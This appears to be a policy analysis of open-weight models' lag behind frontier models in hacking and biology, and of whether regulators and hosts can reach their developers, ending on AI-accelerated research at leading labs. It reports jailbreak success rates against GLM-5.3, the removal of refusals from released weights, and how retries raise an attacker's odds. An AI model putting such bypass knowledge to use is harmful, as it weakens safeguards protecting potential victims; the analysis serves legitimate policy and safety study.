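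AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it didn't adapt its set-up to them. The largest caveat is that both open-weight models matched closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had recorded. How quickly followers matched the earlier models doesn't predict how quickly they will repeat those jumps.

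Followers also made the same work cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's costs could differ.

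### One success in ten

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together that month, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports results that seem to conflict.

K3 was far behind the top American models on most measures. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards taking control. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The top American models achieved it with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 with none.

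On AISI's simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The step counts understate the difference because, as TechInformed points out, later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Still, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done that in earlier tests, and the best of them succeeded six or seven times in ten.

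How much an attacker gains from such a model depends on how many attempts the target allows. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent over ten attempts and 90 per cent over 22. At GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. But one success in ten attempts is too little evidence to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulation also lets an attacker retry without consequences, because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If a company monitors its network, the first failure might end the attack, so K3's average performance is a better guide to the danger than its best performance. K3's best performance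 is the better guide for a company that doesn't monitor its network.

The two tests also require different skills. In the simulated network, a model has to find and follow a route that the designers put there, while in ExploitBench it has to build its own means of attack. By July 2026, an open-weight model could therefore sometimes break into what UK AISI and CAISI call "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone gave it initial access, but it couldn't yet take full control of well-maintained software. The institutes called their results preliminary, partly because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

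### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight models improved at building exploits within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Z.ai's own results, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. On CyberGym, another hacking test, it scored 84.5 per cent, slightly above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

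Outside evaluators confirmed that GLM-5.3 had improved, but not that it had caught up. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed, at least once, three of the 13 multi-stage attack scenarios run by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders. On Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, Barry found GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

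Counting that lag back from August would place GLM-5.3 before Mythos Preview. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compares it directly with Mythos Preview, which would make the lag four to five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting a free rival as dangerous, but Nathan Lambert, who thinks people have exaggerated the dangers of open-weight models, agrees with Anthropic on this point.

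Moonshot tried to release a strong general model without the strongest hacking skills. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its successor to K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement. DeepSeek's smaller V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

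AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on new simulated networks with stronger defences and concludes that the lag has "broadly held". *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores. On a small network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Successful runs with K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. Neither model broke into the best-secured network in 12 attempts. With so few attempts, AISI can't rule out modest differences between the two, and it didn't test how well they build exploits.

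### Is hacking ahead of general capability or behind it?

| Open-weight model | Lag in general capability | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on the simulated network (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months (CAISI) | About 4 months (CAISI), 4 to 7 months (AISI) |
| Best open-weight model | 4 months on average, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months, for GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) |
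| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days (Raschka) | About 5 months (AISI) |

The last two rows suggest that hacking ability spreads more slowly than general capability, and the first two mostly suggest the opposite. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.2 is the fairest, because it used the same statistical method to measure both lags for the same model, and it found a shorter lag in hacking. Epoch AI's two figures describe different models in different months. Raschka and AISI used unrelated tests for K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot had deliberately held back that model's hacking skills. Another study, of models released between 2019 and 2026, found that the open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind in offensive security, according to a newsletter summary reposted by 4o4-ai.

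Even if the lag is longer for hacking, the reason may not be that hacking is dangerous. Followers are slower to catch up on skills they have worked on less, whether or not those skills are dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for example, lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Hacking also depends heavily on programming, the field in which followers have improved most, so a developer who wants only to sell a better coding assistant will probably also produce a model that is better at hacking.

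### The thinner evidence on biology

Neither government's July evaluations measured whether open-weight models have caught up in dangerous biology. AISI tested only hacking and warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology, but recorded only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models and fewer than other Chinese models. This is evidence about its safeguards rather than its ability, since a model can give a long, confident answer that is wrong.

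CAISI did check answers in a test of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 solved 74.5 per cent, GPT-5.5 solved 79.0 and Mythos Preview solved 83.0, each with a margin of error of about three points. The gap is small, but the questions cover legitimate science and are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through dangerous laboratory work.

The most direct comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on a TechCrunch report. The article gives no separate figure for biology and doesn't describe the tasks. For hacking, several organisations have tested a series of models on dozens of tasks with repeated attempts. A regulator could reasonably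 guess that biology follows the same four-to-seven-month schedule, but there is far less evidence for it.

### A matched score is not a matched risk

CAISI measured the American models' hacking skills with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, using versions the public can't get. An open-weight model that matches their scores therefore gives attackers more than one would expect from the scores, because it may be the first model of that strength they can use without interference.

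When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, the model refused none of the tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. The model's refusals therefore seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what it asks for. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests, but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on.

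These tests set only a lower limit on misuse, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. The developer also can't recall the copies. Closed models have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that defeated the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can fix those models for every user at once.

Other factors make the risk smaller than the scores suggest. A model can't supply laboratory equipment, materials or practical skill, which matters most in biology. In hacking, much depends on the target. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Including the set-up and early trials, the researchers spent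 over $100,000 on Firefox. They spent around $100,000 on Google's Chrome, which GLM-5.3 failed to break. They told Firefox's developer, Mozilla, about a flaw the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October.

Defenders can use the same models. Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks advocates of open models give such cases too much weight, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

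Early in the autumn, Lambert argued that the feared harm had not arrived, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. "Black October" followed, a wave of newly disclosed critical flaws and reported break-ins. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

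His inference about April was weak even before October. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had over four months to look for flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 in critical software. A quiet September may therefore show that the delay helped, rather than that it was unnecessary. The October disclosures are just as hard to interpret, because the number of known flaws rises whether defenders or attackers search harder.

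Good defences may not offer lasting protection either. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to break into this network, which its designers had reviewed to make sure it had no known way in. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's leading closed models during 2027.

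## Can regulators reach the developers who follow?

If Moonshot and Z.ai had to meet the same safety requirements as OpenAI and Anthropic, it would matter much less that they catch up within months. Followers undermine developer-focused regulation only when regulators can't reach them. Whether regulators can reach a follower depends largely on which country it works from and whether it publishes its weights.

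| Follower | California and New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company selling a closed model | Duties above 10^26 FLOP, if it does business there | Full duties above 10^25 FLOP, if it sells there | Registration and security checks for services to the Chinese public |
| Chinese company publishing weights | Same test, but little to enforce it with | Full duties above 10^25 FLOP, but no means of retrieving copies | Covers the company's own public service in China more clearly than its downloads |
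| American company publishing weights | Full power to enforce, but the threshold misses most such models | Same duties as a Chinese company, with more assets to fine | Almost no hold |
| Anyone modifying published weights | Unclear, and rarely relevant so far | Only very large modifications | Covers public services in China built on the modified model |

### Foreign companies that sell access

A developer with a closed model has to serve every customer itself or through a partner, so a country's regulators can threaten to cut it off from customers there. The EU can make this threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, both foreign developers of closed models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher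 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Staffing may limit how many more developers the office can pursue. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites research by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose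 models by 2030.

California has less leverage over foreign companies. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. A Chinese company that sold a closed model to Californians could have to answer to the state's courts, but the Act would cover the company only if it had a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment, much of which concerns political content. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, so in practice the measures bind Chinese companies.

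### A fine for a company that isn't there

The EU's AI Act still covers developers who publish their models' weights, since its preamble counts a direct download as one way of putting a model on the market. Articles 53 and 54 excuse open-source developers from much of the required documentation and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. Both exemptions end once a model poses systemic risk, at which point Moonshot would have the same duties as OpenAI.

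Collecting a fine from such a company could be difficult. Three per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue is only about $3 million, so its maximum fine would be the flat €15 million, well over a tenth of its revenue that year. That would be a serious penalty if Z.ai had customers, a subsidiary or bank deposits in Europe. If it had none of these, the Commission would probably need a Chinese court's help to collect the fine, and courts rarely collect another country's regulatory fines. The Commission could also shut the company out of the European market, but a company with no sales there would lose no revenue.

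When Italy's data-protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but people in Italy could still download its R1 model.

Regulators gain more leverage over followers as they start to earn money abroad. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party notes that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that charges European companies for a licence earns income in Europe that the Commission can threaten. It may also lose the open-source exemptions, which cover only models released under a free and open-source licence.

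### Followers at home

American companies that publish weights are the easiest followers for American states to reach, yet the states' laws cover few of their models. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). At six operations per active parameter per token, Reflection would have had to train Beam on about 725 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and on about 72 trillion to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek pretrained V4 on 33 trillion, so Beam is almost certainly below the American threshold and probably below the EU's.

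Legislators in California or New York could cover Reflection by changing a definition, but no definition would help them collect a penalty from developers in Beijing or Hangzhou.

### People who modify released weights

Thousands of people and organizations could also modify a published model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else built. These developers range from hospitals and start-ups to criminals. By the time of the article, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

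Modifying a model can make it much more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Further training on common, harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of real harm, though it is hard to prove that a modification caused an attack.

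The AI Act's preamble says that modifying a model can create a new one, and that whoever modified it then has duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third would cost about $4.7 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars. The EU's test therefore exempts almost all legitimate modifiers, as the Commission intended, but also almost everyone who removes safeguards.

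SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning towards a model's training total, so a company that fine-tuned a model already above 10^26 FLOP might count as a frontier developer. This has mattered little in practice so far, because the open-weight models with published compute estimates are well below that threshold.

Williams and colleagues think a law should cover modifiers only if they are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level and duties on them would meaningfully reduce it. A software company that retrains a model for security work might meet both conditions. A criminal meets only the first, because he will ignore the duties. The researchers would therefore start with voluntary guidance and rules that make the original developer limit the risks of modification. They would add duties for modifiers only where these measures fall short.

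The developer of a closed model can refuse certain kinds of fine-tuning on its service. An open-weight developer has no such control after release, so the equivalent duty would be to test the model with its safeguards removed and decide whether it is still safe enough to publish.

### Washington after Kimi K3

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after releasing the model, letting anyone copy, modify and redistribute them (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). During those eleven days, Washington argued about whether to let Americans use the model.

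*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, lists measures that officials had considered earlier. The Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Security agencies had discussed official warnings to businesses about Chinese models. A proposed executive order would have required American companies hosting those models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any later compromise. Commerce officials had also circulated draft supply-chain rules. Colleagues worried about innovation had blocked these plans, but several of those colleagues had since left the administration. By July officials favoured a mixture of procurement limits, Entity List threats and public warnings, which one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban.

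The experience of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, suggests that an Entity List designation does not block American access to a laboratory's technology, although the article says it effectively would. The company was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, which NIST called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The list mainly restricts what others may export to a company, such as chips, and downloading a published file exports nothing to China.

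Twenty-five companies responded with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", arguing that the United States will lead in AI only if it builds open models that developers everywhere can use. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the signatories (Prior, 2026, *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*). OpenAI joined within days, although it had lobbied for tighter limits on open-weight releases. Anthropic, which had also lobbied for tighter limits, did not sign, and neither did Amazon.

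Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models, Hugging Face distributes the models, and Anthropic loses customers to them. Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

The most developed case for restrictions came from the House committees in November, after a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American telephone carriers installed despite official warnings. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt and rename one, then build it into a product without disclosing its origin. They also argue that state support lets Chinese developers charge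 prices American developers can't match, and that businesses will find it costly to switch once prices rise.

Opponents replied that a ban would reach the wrong people. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that developers in other countries would keep using the models, putting American researchers at a disadvantage. A ban would also do nothing about hacking, since people elsewhere would still have the weights, and it might set back safety talks with Beijing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, worried that researchers would lose access to models they can freely study and modify.

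The two sides were partly arguing about different dangers. A business that depends on a Chinese model may suffer from a hidden flaw in it or a sudden price rise, and the government can reduce those risks by controlling which models businesses use. Such controls don't protect a hospital from an attacker using the same model, because only law-abiding companies obey them. The opponents therefore had the better argument about the misuse that worries supporters of frontier regulation.

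By 15 October the administration had put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had not banned Chinese models from the American market, according to Zhou. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned American developers about distillation but did not warn businesses against using Chinese models.

Congress has focused on the government's own purchases. The 2026 defence authorisation act bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's systems, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes. The ban also covers contractors, though the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

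Two newer proposals would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese companies and covers any model substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. To enforce that clause, officials would have to trace the renamed copies that the House committees describe as hard to find.

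### Should open releases stay behind the frontier?

Some researchers would instead require a gap between the best closed models and the best open ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against this requirement and observes that American companies were already adopting such a gap voluntarily. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS, two days before the more capable GPT-5, which it kept closed. Meta, long the main American advocate of open models, was suggesting it might keep its most advanced ones private.

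A gap gives people time to discover what a new model can do while its developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. The essay argues that a developer's safeguards are only one defence among several. Software companies can fix flaws, banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers can control dangerous materials. Like Howard, it objects to leaving a few firms in control of the best models, since outsiders couldn't inspect them thoroughly or adapt them to fields such as medicine. The essay accepts restrictions only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

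The paper's assessment of the evidence is out of date. In 2025 it could say that even the best models offered attackers only "negligible advantages", but by July 2026 Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network. The paper's fallback proposal has held up better. It says that, if necessary, governments could require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI, and document why they decided to publish.

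A compulsory gap for American developers would make little difference now, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Holding back Amazon's Ergo in December would not have delayed an attacker who could already download the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rule would matter if Meta published Muse Wonder Full, which nearly matched the leader on professional work. A government could therefore limit the evaluation requirement to releases more capable than any model already available to download.

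### Hosts and repositories

Once the weights are public, a regulator can still turn to the companies that store or run them. Few people own enough hardware to run the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Most users will therefore rely on a hosting company, which can check who its customers are, filter their requests and close their accounts. The host can thus restore some of the monitoring that the developer gave up by publishing the weights.

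The proposed executive order would have used this control point clumsily. Nobody can guarantee that a model is secure, so cautious American hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models. A narrower duty to screen customers and report attacks would let legitimate users keep access.

A determined attacker can get around either rule. At $2 per chip-hour, 18 H100s cost $36 an hour, and the attacker can rent them as bare machines and install the model without telling the owner. The attacker can also use hosts outside the United States. Feng reports that Alibaba and Huawei both got K3 working on their own chips, so some of those hosts don't depend on American hardware. Smaller models that fit on a gaming card don't need a host.

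Repositories such as Hugging Face have even less control. They can delete a model's page, which would deter casual users and make modified versions harder to find. But users had downloaded R1 millions of times within eight months, Alibaba runs a large repository too, and people can share the files directly. A repository can do more before publication by holding a new model back until someone has tested it, provided the developer doesn't publish it elsewhere.

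In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have noticed the attack and closed the account if the attacker used its own service, but no host or repository could have intervened if the attacker ran a downloaded copy on private machines.

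### Will Beijing restrain its own developers?

China's government, unlike foreign regulators, can order Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek to test their models before publishing them, or not to publish them at all. The 2023 measures don't clearly do this, since they concern services for the Chinese public. In November 2026, however, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Those standards could bind every Chinese developer at once if they cover the publication of weights. If they cover only services in China, foreign users will still be able to download whatever the companies release.

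Beijing has reasons both to spread Chinese AI models abroad and to restrict access to them. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committees found that state investment funds and subsidised computing help sustain developers that are losing money. The committees also wrote that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

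China's government can act against its developers when it wants to. Stan (2026), citing The Information, reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the country's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September. The investigation concerned data that may have reached Anthropic, not the safety of the companies' models. The NSA, CISA and FBI believe that Chinese companies collected American models' outputs for distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". If so, officials tolerated conduct that helped Chinese developers but acted when Chinese data might have gone abroad.

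The developers have taken some precautions of their own. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, Moonshot removed some hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek has set conditions for releasing its future models. But a company that holds back alone may lose users to rivals that don't. A national rule would remove that disadvantage among Chinese companies.

Such a rule might not make anyone else safer. If Beijing restricted its best models to keep an advantage, foreign attackers would find them harder to get, but so would foreign defenders, and foreign regulators would have no way to inspect them.

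## Could the leading companies pull further ahead?

Developers that regulators can't reach would matter less if they fell far behind the leading companies. So far, open-weight models have mostly stayed within about four to eight months of the best closed ones. But that record comes largely from years when people did nearly all AI research themselves. The leading companies now use their own models for a growing share of that research, and they can keep the best models to themselves.

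### A loop that rivals can't join

A company could pull further ahead by building a model that makes its researchers more productive. They would find better training methods sooner and use them to build a stronger model, which would speed up their next round of research. Rivals can rent or distil the company's public models, but not a model it keeps to itself. Revenue strengthens this loop by paying for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026.

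To double a company's overall progress, this loop has to make the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity.

Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency accounts for a share *a* of that growth and compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency must improve 1 + 1/*a* times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. That is three times as fast if *a* is a half, and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

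Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour, L, and experiment compute, E, matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(L × E)

If E doesn't change, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

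Under this formula, having more experiment compute still keeps a leader ahead when everyone has AI assistants. A follower with equally good assistants but a tenth of the experiment compute would make discoveries about a third as fast. The formula also gives a reason to expect the loop to slow down, because each doubling of the pace takes four times as much labour unless experiment compute grows too.

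### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. The team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time people, reviewed internal data and interviewed around 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

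METR is very unsure of its estimate of about 2 and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

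When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though other factors probably helped in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

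Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that its rivals don't already know this information and could use it if it were published. The redactions are therefore some evidence that secret methods protect the lead.

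A lasting difference in pace would soon widen the lag. If a leader four months ahead of a follower doubled its pace while the follower kept its old one, then over the next year the leader would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower would make 12. The follower would then be at a level the leader had passed eight months earlier, so the lag would have doubled. The gap in ability would have quadrupled, from four months' worth of progress at the old pace to 16.

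Nothing that dramatic has happened publicly since October 2025. Either the followers have sped up too, or the leaders haven't released all their gains.

### The models Anthropic hasn't released

In December 2026, Kaplan published a chart of Anthropic's models that included three it had never released. 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Available to the public | Score |
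|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Yes | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August | No | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | No | 181.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | Yes | 176.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Yes | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | No | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But Anthropic's internal model from September clearly outscored the best model it was selling in November. Its staff have since started using the November model.

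The best public score on this list rose 9.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model equals about three and a half months of progress. The usual lag figures are measured from public releases and omit this gap, so a trailing developer may be several months further behind Anthropic's actual frontier than they suggest.

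It is too early to say that the private lead is growing. The best internal model was 4.4 points ahead of the best released Claude model in September and 6.9 points ahead in November, but the lead shrinks whenever Anthropic releases a new model.

OpenAI is in a similar position. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has disclosed an unreleased model from November that predicts the company's own code more accurately than GPT-6.2 Astra does. He thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

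The internal models also change how fast AI seems to be progressing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. A regulator watching public releases would probably have made the same mistake.

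Keeping a model private also hides what is possible. OpenAI concealed o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek still learned from the model's release that such a model could exist. Rivals can't learn this from an unreleased model until someone talks about it. Kaplan and Pachocki have now said publicly roughly how much improvement is available. They haven't said how to achieve it, but employees who change jobs can bring that knowledge to rivals.

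### Can AI do the research by itself?

If AI could invent new training methods without people, a company could run the loop as fast as its chips allowed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results of a test of this that Epoch AI ran in October. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for training language models after pretraining. They compared the models' methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

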